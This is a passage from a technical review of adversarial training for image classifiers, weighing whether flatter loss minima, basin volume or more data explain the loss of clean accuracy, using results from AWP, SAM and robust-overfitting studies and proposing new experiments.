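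These networks fitted their training data, so the worse-generalisation explanation could apply to them. But a shortage of training data would produce the same numbers, and Raghunathan and colleagues favour that explanation. They support it with an artificial problem in which the correct function is a staircase.

Raghunathan and colleagues studied a problem in which nearly all inputs are whole numbers and the correct output equals the input, plus some noise. The few other inputs are slightly above or below a whole number, and their correct output is that of the nearest whole number. The researchers fit smooth curves to examples of this function, with a penalty for bending. Given a few examples, ordinary training finds a nearly straight line, which is right for almost every input. Adversarial training must keep the curve level around each training input, so the curve it fits has steps.

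With 40 examples, the robust, stepped curve generalises worse than a straight line. If the training inputs go no higher than 4, for instance, the line predicts about 8 for an input of 8, while a curve that has levelled off at 4 predicts a value much closer to 4. With 25,000 examples, the robust curve is more accurate. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct function flat, so that the robust solution was simple, adversarial training helped at every sample size.

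Basin size cannot explain the poor generalisation in this example. The loss is convex, so training can find the best solution however narrow the region around it is. The curve's predictions are linear in its weights and the loss is squared error, so the Hessian of the clean training error, excluding the penalty for bending, is the same at every setting of the weights. The straight line and the staircase therefore have the same curvature on the clean loss surface, but one generalises worse. Adversarial training can thus harm clean generalisation without sharpening the clean loss, though image classifiers may behave differently.

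Raghunathan and colleagues looked for the same dependence on data in CIFAR-10. They trained small wide residual networks on fractions of the training set from a fortieth to the whole, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Every network fit all its clean training images, and most of the robust networks fit more than 98% of the attacked images. The difference in clean test error between robust and ordinary networks shrank as the training set grew.

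Fan and colleagues found that more training data made the basins of ordinary networks smaller. If the same holds for robust networks, they regain their lost accuracy as their basins shrink, which contradicts the explanation that smaller basins generalise worse. Raghunathan and colleagues expect enough data to restore all the lost accuracy, but this extrapolates beyond the 50,000 images they had. The trend also does not hold for very small training sets, since robust networks trained on about 100 images were sometimes slightly more accurate than ordinary ones.

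The MNIST result from Raghunathan and colleagues is closer to a case of training missing a better solution. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on MNIST, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to training that had not converged. When they drew the starting weights differently, adversarial training converged faster and reached the same robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. An accurate robust solution therefore existed, but training had missed it because of a poor starting point. The experiment gives no evidence that this solution had a small basin.

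### What separates the two cases

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained networks with many budgets. They defined the robust interpolation threshold as the smallest budget at which a network misclassifies more than 2% of its attacked training images. Below the threshold, the network fits nearly all of these images, but its clean test error already grows with the budget, so the accuracy must be lost in generalising. Above it, the network increasingly fails to fit attacked images, and eventually clean ones too.

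The threshold depends on the length of training as well as on the network. When Yu and colleagues stopped training after 100 epochs instead of 200, they reached the threshold at a smaller budget. The same architecture at the same budget can therefore lose accuracy in fitting or in generalising, depending on when training stops.

A shortage of weights is an unlikely reason for the poor fit in Sanyal's table. Shorter training or stronger regularisation is more likely. The small networks that Raghunathan and colleagues trained have roughly a tenth as many weights as a ResNet-50, yet they fit every clean training image when trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of 0.87, more than three times the 0.25 at which the ResNet-50 began to fit poorly.

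Yu and colleagues also separated the test error into bias and variance. They trained networks on separate halves of the training set and compared their predictions. Variance measures how much the predictions differ between networks, and bias measures the error of the average prediction. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average squared error is 0.41, made up of a bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.16. If both gave it 0.36, the error would still be about 0.41, but all of it would be bias.

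On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, bias rose steadily with the perturbation budget and made up most of the error. Variance rose, peaked near the robust interpolation threshold and then fell.

The usual argument that sharp minima generalise badly assumes that the shift between the training loss and the loss on new data depends on which images were in the training set. Networks trained on different halves of the data should then make different mistakes, which would appear as variance. Yu's networks mostly made the same mistakes, which fits poorly with this argument. One would expect this result if adversarial training discards useful features, or if it always misses the accurate solutions and finds similar, worse ones.

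Lower confidence probably accounts for some of the bias, because a correct prediction with a probability of 0.6 still adds a squared error of 0.16. But the networks also misclassified a larger share of clean test images as the budget grew, so lower confidence does not explain all of the bias.

Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they added fresh random noise to the images in every batch, with no attacker. Networks can therefore show this pattern of errors without the extra curvature that an adapting attacker adds. But the noise was often much stronger than a typical attack, with a variance of up to 1 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

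### Robust overfitting

Networks trained with different budgets differ in many ways. Robust overfitting is a cleaner test because the loss surface sharpens during a single training run, while the architecture, data and budget stay the same.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% just after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the network kept getting better at classifying attacked training images. Over the same period, clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

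The table compares the epoch with the lowest robust test error to the average of the last five epochs, for networks trained against PGD attacks.

| Dataset and norm | Robust test error, best epoch | Robust test error, end | Clean test error, best epoch | Clean test error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
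| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

Robust error rose in every case, but clean error fell in five of the eight. The exceptions are CIFAR-100 with ℓ2 attacks and both ImageNet runs, where clean error rose sharply. The ImageNet runs are unusual because Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had already trained and released. The ImageNet results were also unstable. In the ℓ∞ run, clean error had a standard deviation of 14 points over the last five epochs. Four more CIFAR-10 runs used other training methods. Clean error fell in three of them, but in the fourth it rose from 15.7% to 33.9%.

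Xu and Zhang found that curvature rises over the same period on CIFAR-10 with the same learning-rate schedule. Stutz and colleagues also saw the largest eigenvalue rise during robust overfitting. Sharpness measured relative to the size of the weights rose too, so the sharpening is more than a side effect of changing weight sizes. Stopping training early gave them a flatter network and lowered robust test error from 62.8% to 54.6%.

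Sharpness on the adversarial surface is thus associated with robust accuracy, but often not with clean accuracy. In most of these runs, the network probably ended up in a much sharper region, yet it classified clean images slightly better. This is strong evidence that sharpness on the adversarial surface doesn't directly cause most of the clean errors. It doesn't prove that sharpness is harmless, because lower learning rates usually improve accuracy by reducing random movement of the weights, and that improvement could have hidden a small loss of accuracy from sharpness.

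The result also shows that the generalisation gap can be misleading. Clean training accuracy almost certainly rose by more than half a point as the CIFAR-10 network continued to fit its training images, so its clean gap must have widened. Judged by the gap alone, the network would seem to have become worse on clean images, when it had become slightly better. Its total disadvantage compared with an ordinary network barely changed between the best epoch and the end of training, but less of it came from poor fitting and more from poor generalisation.

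Yu and colleagues used the same architecture and schedule, and found that stopping at epoch 100 reduced the squared error when the budget was small. This need not conflict with Rice's figures. Squared error penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it can rise with longer training even if the number of mistakes does not.

It is less clear that sharpness causes even the robust errors. Xu and Zhang argue that it does, because the weights keep fluctuating during training, and fluctuations raise the loss more in sharp directions. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady state, their formulas give the average extra loss in one direction as

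> ½ · ηγ / [(1 − κ)(2 − ηλ/(1 + κ))]

where η is the learning rate, κ the momentum setting, γ the variance of the gradient noise and λ the curvature. Cutting the learning rate tenfold cuts the extra loss about tenfold, which could explain the brief improvement in robust accuracy. Afterwards, λ grew about fourfold and γ about twofold. But λ has a surprisingly small effect, because a sharper direction also holds the weights more tightly. If λ rose from 10% to 40% of the limit at which training becomes unstable, the extra loss would grow by only half. Doubling γ would double it. By this formula, noisier gradients could matter more than sharpness.

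Rice and colleagues tried several smoother learning-rate schedules, and robust overfitting still occurred. On SVHN it began before the first learning-rate cut, but they had started that training at a rate of 0.01, the rate at which robust overfitting begins on CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that a high learning rate keeps the weights out of sharp regions. In 2025, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* proposed a new remedy for robust overfitting.

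All these sharpness measurements use the adversarial loss, so they don't rule out a link between clean sharpness and clean accuracy. The clean loss might not have become sharper, since a network that fits its clean training images more confidently tends to have a flatter clean loss. Testing for the link would require measuring the clean Hessian throughout robust overfitting.

Robust overfitting is also modest evidence against the missed-solution explanation. If accurate robust solutions lie in sharp regions that training can't reach at a high learning rate, lowering the rate should help training find them. On CIFAR-10, training did move into sharper regions at the lower rate, but clean error fell by only half a point while robust error rose by eight points. The evidence is only modest because the accurate solutions could still lie in small basins that training never reached.

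## Does accuracy return with flatter minima or more data?

A more direct test of the volume explanation is to train robust networks to reach flatter minima and check whether they classify clean images better. Flattening usually improves robust accuracy, but it raises clean accuracy on some tasks and lowers it on others. Extra training data tends to improve both robust and clean accuracy. Networks with about equally flat minima can differ by several points in clean accuracy, so flatness is at most a small part of the explanation.

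### How AWP works

The best-known flattening method is AWP, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). Adversarial training looks for the worst change δ to each image. AWP also looks for the worst change v to the weights, which is the same for every image in a batch:

> min over θ of max over v of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

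In each layer, v can be at most γ times as long as the layer's weights, where γ is a small number such as 0.005. Because this limit is relative, a network can't look flatter just by having larger weights. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run PGD for ten steps on a batch of images, against the current weights θ.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and find the direction in weight space that raises their average loss fastest. Move the weights that way, up to the limit in each layer.
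3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the moved weights, θ + v, and take a normal training step with it.
4. Subtract v again.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) updates the weights θ using the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. One uphill step in weight space is enough to find that point, since five or ten steps gave almost the same robustness. AWP adds about 8% to training time.

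This favours the flatter of two minima that fit the data equally well, because the same move raises the loss more in a sharper basin. If the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 100 instead of 10, the loss rises ten times as much.

AWP flattens the adversarial surface. Wu and colleagues plotted the surface along random directions and found that it became flatter as they increased γ, and Xu and Zhang found that AWP limited the growth of the top eigenvalues. But these results don't show how much AWP enlarges the basin. AWP targets the steepest directions, which contribute little to volume, and nobody seems to have estimated the volume of a basin found with AWP.

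Flatness alone also does not produce robustness. Wu and colleagues tried random changes to the weights instead of the worst-case changes AWP uses. These flattened the loss surface about as much as AWP with γ = 0.005, but only when the changes were as large as the weights. Changes that large made the network hard to train and lowered its robust accuracy on both training and test images. AWP had the same problem at γ = 0.02, which gave the flattest surface and the smallest robust generalisation gap but lower robust accuracy.

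Wu and colleagues also justify AWP theoretically, with a PAC-Bayes bound on the robust error. The bound contains the training error, a term for flatness, and a term that depends on the KL divergence. In a network with 11 million weights, the divergence is about 55 billion for random noise of the same overall size as an AWP perturbation with γ = 0.01. With 50,000 training images, that makes the last term about 4,200. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound motivates AWP but gives no guarantee about it.

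### Clean accuracy goes up or down depending on the task

Wu and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with and without AWP on three datasets, using budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and 128/255 (about 0.5) for ℓ2 attacks. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with PGD as the attack.

| Dataset and norm | Robust accuracy, without AWP | Robust accuracy, with AWP | Clean accuracy, without AWP | Clean accuracy, with AWP |
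|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 44.49% | 55.87% | 89.85% | 92.59% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 65.03% | 67.73% | 93.25% | 95.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 44.44% | 54.73% | 84.56% | 81.11% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 65.93% | 72.08% | 88.96% | 89.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 20.82% | 30.28% | 54.61% | 54.39% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 35.27% | 44.66% | 60.50% | 64.40% |

Robust accuracy rose in all six cases. Clean accuracy rose in four, fell by 3.45 points in one and barely changed in the other. Comparing each network at its most robust epoch instead gives the same directions of change.

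The four gains are the best evidence that robust networks lose some clean accuracy because of sharpness. To judge their size, we can compare them with the ordinary PreActResNet-18 in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), which reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on CIFAR-100. Against that baseline, with ℓ2 attacks, AWP recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about a seventh on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the most studied setting, it widened the accuracy gap from 9.9 points to 13.4.

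Zhang and colleagues report the same mixed result on CIFAR-10, where AWP lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0% with ℓ∞ attacks but raised it from 89.2% to 89.7% with ℓ2 attacks. They suggest that perturbing images and weights together makes training much harder. That would explain the pattern, since house numbers are easier to classify than the CIFAR photographs, and the ℓ2 attacks are weaker than the ℓ∞ ones. If a network can easily fit its training images, a slightly harder task reduces overfitting and barely worsens the fit, but if the network already has trouble fitting them, the added difficulty leaves more images unfitted.

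The effect on clean accuracy is smaller in larger networks. Wu and colleagues added AWP, with γ = 0.005, to five kinds of adversarial training for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose with all five, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. Clean accuracy rose by up to 0.7 points with three of the methods and fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points with the other two.

None of these comparisons holds robustness fixed, so the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy could hide a benefit from flatness. For example, a network that becomes ten points more robust and three points less accurate on clean images may have moved along that trade-off. A fairer test would compare networks with similar robustness but different sharpness.

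### Equally flat, unequally accurate

Stutz and colleagues provide such comparisons. They trained dozens of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, nearly all with a budget of 8/255, and varied the training method. For each network they measured how much the adversarial loss rises when the weights change at random:

> sharpness = average over ν of [ max over δ of L(θ + ν, x + δ, y) ] − max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

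Here ν is a random change to the weights, and its length in each layer is at most half that of the layer's weights. They ran the attack again after every change, because an attack on the old weights would underestimate the new loss. They averaged the result over ten random changes and 1,000 test images. A value of zero means the surface is perfectly flat. Leaving out both attacks gives the corresponding measure for the clean surface.

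| Training | Sharpness, adversarial loss | Sharpness, clean loss | Clean training error | Clean test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.22 | 0.21 | 0.33% | 20.20% | 62.8% |
| AWP, strength 0.001 | 1.44 | 0.34 | 1.34% | 18.75% | 58.7% |
| AWP, strength 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 7.34% | 20.05% | 55.0% |
| AWP, strength 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 13.52% | 21.40% | 54.3% |
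| Entropy-SGD | 0.27 | 0.08 | 9.03% | 24.53% | 57.6% |
| AutoAugment | 0.49 | 0.13 | 12.25% | 16.89% | 54.0% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 0.12 | 12.60% | 16.96% | 48.9% |

Entropy-SGD is a training algorithm designed to find wide regions of low loss. AutoAugment applies heavy distortions, such as large shifts, to the training images, using rules that an automated search found for CIFAR-10.

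Among the three AWP networks, clean error rises as sharpness falls on both surfaces. The one with the lowest clean error of the three is sharper than the network trained without AWP. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest network in the table and the worst clean error. Stutz and colleagues don't report how much clean error varies between training runs, so the 1.35-point difference between the two stronger AWP settings could partly be chance, though differences of four points or more are harder to attribute to chance.

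The network trained with AutoAugment and the one trained with AWP at strength 0.01 have the same architecture and budget, almost the same robust error and similar clean training error. The AutoAugment network is slightly sharper on average on both surfaces, but its clean test error is 4.5 points lower. If sharpness were the main cause of clean errors, the AWP network should have been at least as accurate.

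The network trained with extra unlabelled images gives a similar result. It closely matches the stronger AWP network in average sharpness and training error, but its clean test error is 4.4 points lower and it is more robust. The match is imperfect because this network is flatter in the worst directions. The AutoAugment network, however, is much sharper than the AWP network in the worst directions of the clean surface (15.01 against 6.17), although it is flatter in the worst directions of the adversarial surface. These worst-case figures are noisy. When Stutz and colleagues retrained their baseline, its worst-case adversarial sharpness changed from 6.49 to 5.1.

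If small basins make robust networks generalise worse, AWP should shrink the clean generalisation gap and raise clean test accuracy. In the table, the gap did shrink, from 19.9 points without AWP to 7.9 at strength 0.01. But test accuracy did not rise, because accuracy on clean training images fell by about 13 points. The smaller gap partly reflects a poorer fit, as in the earlier comparison of networks with different budgets.

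Stutz and colleagues also measured the sharpness of eight published networks from RobustBench, and flat minima again had no clean-accuracy advantage. The sharpest network, at 0.70, was trained with extra unlabelled images and misclassified 10.31% of clean test images. The flattest, at 0.08, misclassified 14.87%. This comparison is less controlled than the one between AutoAugment and AWP because the networks differ in architecture and training method.

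The flattest of the eight is probably flat because its confidence is very low. Its average clean loss was 1.84, not far below the 2.30 that a network would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. Such a network produces small differences between class scores, so even large changes to the weights may not raise its loss much. High confidence lowers the curvature at the trained weights, but a large change to those weights can make a confident network confidently wrong, and its loss then rises steeply.

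Stutz and colleagues found that the Hessian eigenvalues of the clean loss rose during robust overfitting, late in adversarial training. Worst-case sharpness of the clean loss also rose, though average-case sharpness did not follow the overfitting closely. The clean surface therefore became steeper in its steepest directions. In most of the runs by Rice and colleagues, clean test error fell slightly during the same phase. The two studies used different networks, but together they suggest that a sharper clean surface need not mean more clean errors.

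### Sharpness is a poor predictor of the robust gap

Stutz and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.85) between average sharpness and robust test loss across their networks. But they measured both on test images, and a larger study that measured sharpness on training images found no consistent link between sharpness and the robust generalisation gap.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied eight choices, including the architecture, the training method, the batch size, early stopping, extra data and the use of AWP. They measured how sharpness relates to the robust gap using Kendall's τ, which is calculated over all pairs of networks. It is 1 if the sharper network in every pair has the larger gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and close to 0 if there is no pattern.

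| Sharpness measure | All networks | Networks that fit attacked images fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, clean loss | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| Worst-case, adversarial loss | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| The same, corrected for the size of the weights | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Average-case, as in Stutz and colleagues | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Weight change that accuracy can tolerate, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 |

The right-hand column covers networks with an average loss of 1.5 or less on attacked training images. Most values are negative or close to zero. For the average-case measure, the sharper network had the smaller robust gap in about 68% of pairs.

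The last measure is an apparent exception. Kim and colleagues attribute its high correlation with the robust gap to its ability to separate robust networks from non-robust ones. A network with no robustness fails under attack on training and test images alike, so it has almost no robust gap. A measure can therefore predict the gap well just by identifying these networks. When they left out networks with a high adversarial loss, the correlation fell by more than half.

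The gap was mainly associated with how well a network fitted its attacked training images. Networks with a lower adversarial training loss tended to have larger gaps (correlation −0.78). This may also explain why flatter networks sometimes had larger gaps, because a network that has memorised its training images generalises poorly, but its confidence makes it look flat.

The two studies' results conflict less for robust test accuracy, where Kim and colleagues found that flatter networks tended to do better, with a τ of −0.42 for the average-case measure. A flat network can have good robust accuracy and still have a larger gap than a network that never learned to resist attacks.

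Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether training used AWP. Within these pairs, worst-case sharpness on attacked images correlated only weakly with the robust gap (average τ = 0.08), though the last measure in the table reached 0.61. AWP can therefore reduce the gap without consistently changing the usual measures of sharpness, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to flatness. All of these results use a ten-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, and none concern clean accuracy.

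*Position* (2025) raises a related worry, that many measures of generalisation in deep networks are less stable than generalisation itself. Modest changes to the network's size, the training algorithm or the stopping point hardly affect how well a network generalises, so a measure that captures the real causes should hardly change either.

### Flattening an ordinary network

Like AWP, SAM changes the weights in the direction that most increases the loss, but it trains on clean images. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM makes ordinary networks somewhat more robust without lowering clean accuracy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) had already reported this effect. The table gives results for a PreActResNet-18 under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual budget. The parameter ρ sets the size of SAM's weight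 change.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Robustness rises by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues highlight a larger gain on CIFAR-100, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but they measure it against a network trained with Adam, which was less robust than one trained with plain gradient descent. The CIFAR-10 gain is also somewhat uncertain, because they report robust accuracy at ρ = 0.3 as 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The gain was smaller in other architectures, at 2.4 points in a wide residual network and 2.9 in a vision transformer. They chose ρ from smaller values for at least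 the wide residual network.

Even at this small budget, SAM is much less robust than adversarial training. A fairer comparison is with adversarial training that uses a tiny budget. On CIFAR-100, training with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255 gave 74.3% clean accuracy, 4.4 points less than SAM, and 57.9% robust accuracy, more than twice SAM's. SAM's results therefore don't show that a network can be flat, accurate and robust at the usual budget.

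It is also unclear that flatness produces the robustness. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM often leads to sharper solutions, and Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that SAM changes which features a network uses. They analyse a linear classifier on data much like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones of mean η. Let W be the ratio of the strong feature's weight to the combined weight of the weak ones. If W* is its value after ordinary training, then

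> adversarial training: W = W* · η / (η − ε)
>
> SAM, for small ρ: W ≈ W* · (1 + ⅔ρ²)

With η = 0.03, an attack budget of 0.015 doubles the ratio, while a SAM perturbation of 0.1 raises it by less than 1%. In this model, SAM changes the classifier in the same direction as adversarial training but by much less, which fits its modest robustness and the lack of any loss in clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to deep networks.

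### Extra data raises both kinds of accuracy

Labelled images are scarce, but adversarial training can also use unlabelled ones. In robust self-training, an ordinary network first predicts labels for the unlabelled images, and a new network then trains adversarially on both sets. Some of the predicted labels are wrong, but the extra images still help the new network learn much more about what each class looks like.

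Wu and colleagues' results for wide networks give a rough estimate of how much extra data helps. Two of the methods use the same loss, which combines the clean loss with a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. Without extra images, the network reached 84.65% clean accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack. With them, a slightly shallower network reached 89.69% and 59.53%. Extra data therefore raised clean accuracy by about five points and robust accuracy by more than six at the same budget.

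Adding AWP to the network with extra data lowered clean accuracy to 88.25% and raised robust accuracy by only half a point. If sharpness were still lowering that network's clean accuracy, AWP should have raised it.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on Bunzel's list, a more recent model, reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. It has less than half the clean error of Wu and colleagues' network trained without extra images, and it is far more robust. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at a given budget is therefore not fixed, though robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. The web-scale ImageNet network described earlier also had better clean and robust accuracy than the most robust ImageNet network on Bunzel's list.

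It is hard to say how much of this progress comes from data, because the leading networks are also larger and use other improvements. Their training data also varies. Kim and colleagues note that RobustBench includes models trained on images from diffusion models, which learn to generate new images like those in their training set. Generated images can give a classifier many more examples of the patterns in the original data, but they can't add information that the generator never learned.

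Extra data also helps ordinary networks, so adding it only to the robust network understates the accuracy lost to robust training. To find out how much of the accuracy gap comes from a shortage of data, researchers would need to give both networks the same extra images and see whether the gap shrinks. It shrank in Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, but those used at most 50,000 images and small perturbation budgets.

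Extra data can raise accuracy without a matching change in sharpness, which is evidence against the claim that small basins cause poor generalisation. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that training misses the accurate solution because its basin is small. In the ordinary networks that Fan and colleagues studied, more data eliminated the large basins of inaccurate solutions. If robust networks behave the same way, extra data could restore accuracy while the accurate solution's basin stays small.

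## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

Past experiments usually changed several things at once. AWP, for example, alters training loss and robustness as well as flatness. Four proposed experiments could separate the explanations better, and each relies heavily on published methods.

### Varying the data and the budget together

More training data makes basins smaller and networks more accurate. A larger perturbation budget may also make basins smaller, but it lowers clean accuracy. An experiment that varied both would show whether volume predicts accuracy among networks trained with the same data and budget. No published study appears to have done this with adversarially trained deep networks.

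Researchers could train one small convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 with five ℓ∞ perturbation budgets (0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255) and five nested training sets of 3,000 to 50,000 images. Twenty networks per combination would make 500 in total, fewer than the 1,344 that Kim and colleagues trained. In each combination, ten networks would differ only in their random seed. The other ten would use AWP at several strengths (or SAM when the budget is 0) to widen the range of basin volumes.

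The experiment should measure each network's basin volume on both the clean and adversarial loss surfaces. A fixed loss threshold would give many robust networks zero volume, so the threshold should be 0.1 above each network's own loss on that surface, with margins of 0.03 and 0.3 as checks. The main question is whether networks with larger basins are more accurate on clean test images when the budget and training set are held fixed.

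Comparing all 500 networks at once could give the wrong answer. Even if larger basins improve accuracy, networks trained on 50,000 images would have smaller basins and higher accuracy than those trained on 3,000, so the overall correlation could be negative. This is Simpson's paradox, which Kim and colleagues found to be a serious problem in their own data. With 20 networks per combination, a correlation within one combination would have to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. Pooling the within-combination differences would lower that threshold to about 0.09.

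A pooled figure can also hide failures, so the results should include the correlation for each of the 25 combinations. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether each of 24 measures of generalisation worked on ordinary networks across many training conditions, not just on average. None did, and some failed when the size of the training set changed.

Experiments also need to control separately for training loss, because a network that fits poorly differs from one that fits well in both its basin and its accuracy. Kim and colleagues grouped networks whose average losses on attacked training images differed by at most 0.1. Within these groups, the one flatness measure that had predicted the robust generalisation gap well no longer did, and its correlation with the gap averaged −0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Without this control, researchers could easily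 mistake differences in fit for an effect of volume.

To control for confidence, researchers can multiply each network's class scores by a constant, chosen so that all the networks have the same average confidence on the images used. This doesn't change any classification. They should scale the scores rather than the last layer's weights, because scaling the weights would also change the size of the steps. They can also define the basin as the region where the training error rate rises by less than one percentage point, since confidence doesn't affect the error rate.

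Filter normalisation is the usual correction for layer rescaling. *Position* recommends auditing measures of generalisation for fragility. A simple audit here is to multiply one layer's weights by ten, divide the next layer's by ten, and check that the measured volume barely changes, as it should with a good measure.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes the problem more completely by treating all weight settings connected by rescaling as a single point. In the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the product w₁w₂ identifies that point. The curvature with respect to the product is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the largest Hessian eigenvalue differs greatly between the two. But the theorems assume squared error and a network that fits every training example exactly. Robust classifiers usually train on cross-entropy and often fit their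 training data poorly, so the method would need more work before it could be applied to them.

Robust networks may also have a few very steep directions, which the plain volume estimator handles badly. Sampling flat directions more often improves the estimate but can bias comparisons between networks, so Scherlis and Belrose always report the plain estimate beside it. For large networks, this improved version relies on Adam's gradient averages, which describe the adversarial loss surface if the network is robust. Researchers would need to recompute these averages from clean images before measuring the clean surface.

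The amount of computation is manageable. Fifty random directions were enough to show the trends that Fan and colleagues found, and a binary search needs only about ten loss evaluations per direction. With 50 directions, 1,000 training images and a ten-step attack at every evaluation, measuring one adversarial volume would take about as much computation as nine epochs of adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10. The volumes of all 500 networks should be measured on the same 1,000 images.

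Researchers can use the same networks to test the missed-solution explanation. A robust network trained on 50,000 images is also a candidate solution for the 3,000-image problem, so they can measure it on the adversarial surface of those 3,000 images and compare it with networks trained only on them. If it fits the 3,000 images about as well and is more accurate but has a much smaller basin, then training on those images alone missed a better robust solution. Fan and colleagues found this pattern in ordinary networks.

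### Counting robust networks with binary weights

Pakman and colleagues counted networks with weights of +1 and −1, and their method could count robust ones with one change. It would treat a training image as correctly classified only if the network also classifies it correctly under attack, while still measuring test accuracy on clean images. This would give the number of weight settings with perfect adversarial training accuracy at each level of clean test accuracy. Nobody appears to have published such a count for adversarially trained deep networks.

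The experiment would compare typical solutions with networks trained adversarially on the same images. Pakman and colleagues trained their binary networks with BinaryConnect, which updates a real-valued copy of each weight but uses only its sign in the network. Researchers would also need to repeat the whole experiment without attacks, because networks trained by gradient descent were more accurate than the typical solution even in ordinary training. They could then compare how much robustness lowers the most common test accuracy among solutions with how much it lowers the accuracy of trained networks.

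If typical robust weight settings lose as much accuracy as the adversarially trained network, the training procedure is not the cause. If researchers also know of accurate robust settings and these are extremely rare, their small volume would explain why training misses them. If the typical robust setting is instead more accurate than the trained network, something about adversarial training lowers accuracy.

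To find accurate robust settings, researchers could train a binary network adversarially on all 60,000 MNIST images and check that it withstands attacks on the 600 images used in the count. They would then have to extend the count up to that network's test accuracy, because the original runs covered a range of only ten percentage points.

This design does not need the usual controls, because weights of +1 and −1 cannot be rescaled, error counts do not depend on confidence, and every network in the count fits the training images equally well. However, it has other problems.

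There may be no weight setting with perfect adversarial training accuracy. For a perceptron with continuous weights and random labels, Malatesta gives the largest number of examples per weight that it can fit with margin κ:

> α(κ) = 1 / [κG(κ) + (κ² + 1)H(−κ)]

G is the density of the standard normal distribution, and H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The limit falls from 2 examples per weight at κ = 0 to 0.52 at κ = 1. Real images are easier to fit than random labels, but fitting them still requires a small enough budget and training set.

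An experiment can relax the requirement by allowing a few errors. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) multiplies a weight setting's contribution to the total by e^(−β) for each training example it gets wrong. With β = 3, a setting with one error counts about 5% as much as one with none. But settings with more errors can be so numerous that they still make up most of the total, so researchers should check that the answer does not depend on β.

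The random walk could also get stuck, because it flips only three to nine weights at a time and rejects any network with more than five training errors. If robust solutions in these networks are as isolated as typical solutions in the binary perceptron, the walk might explore only a few of them. So it should allow many more errors and be run from several starting points.

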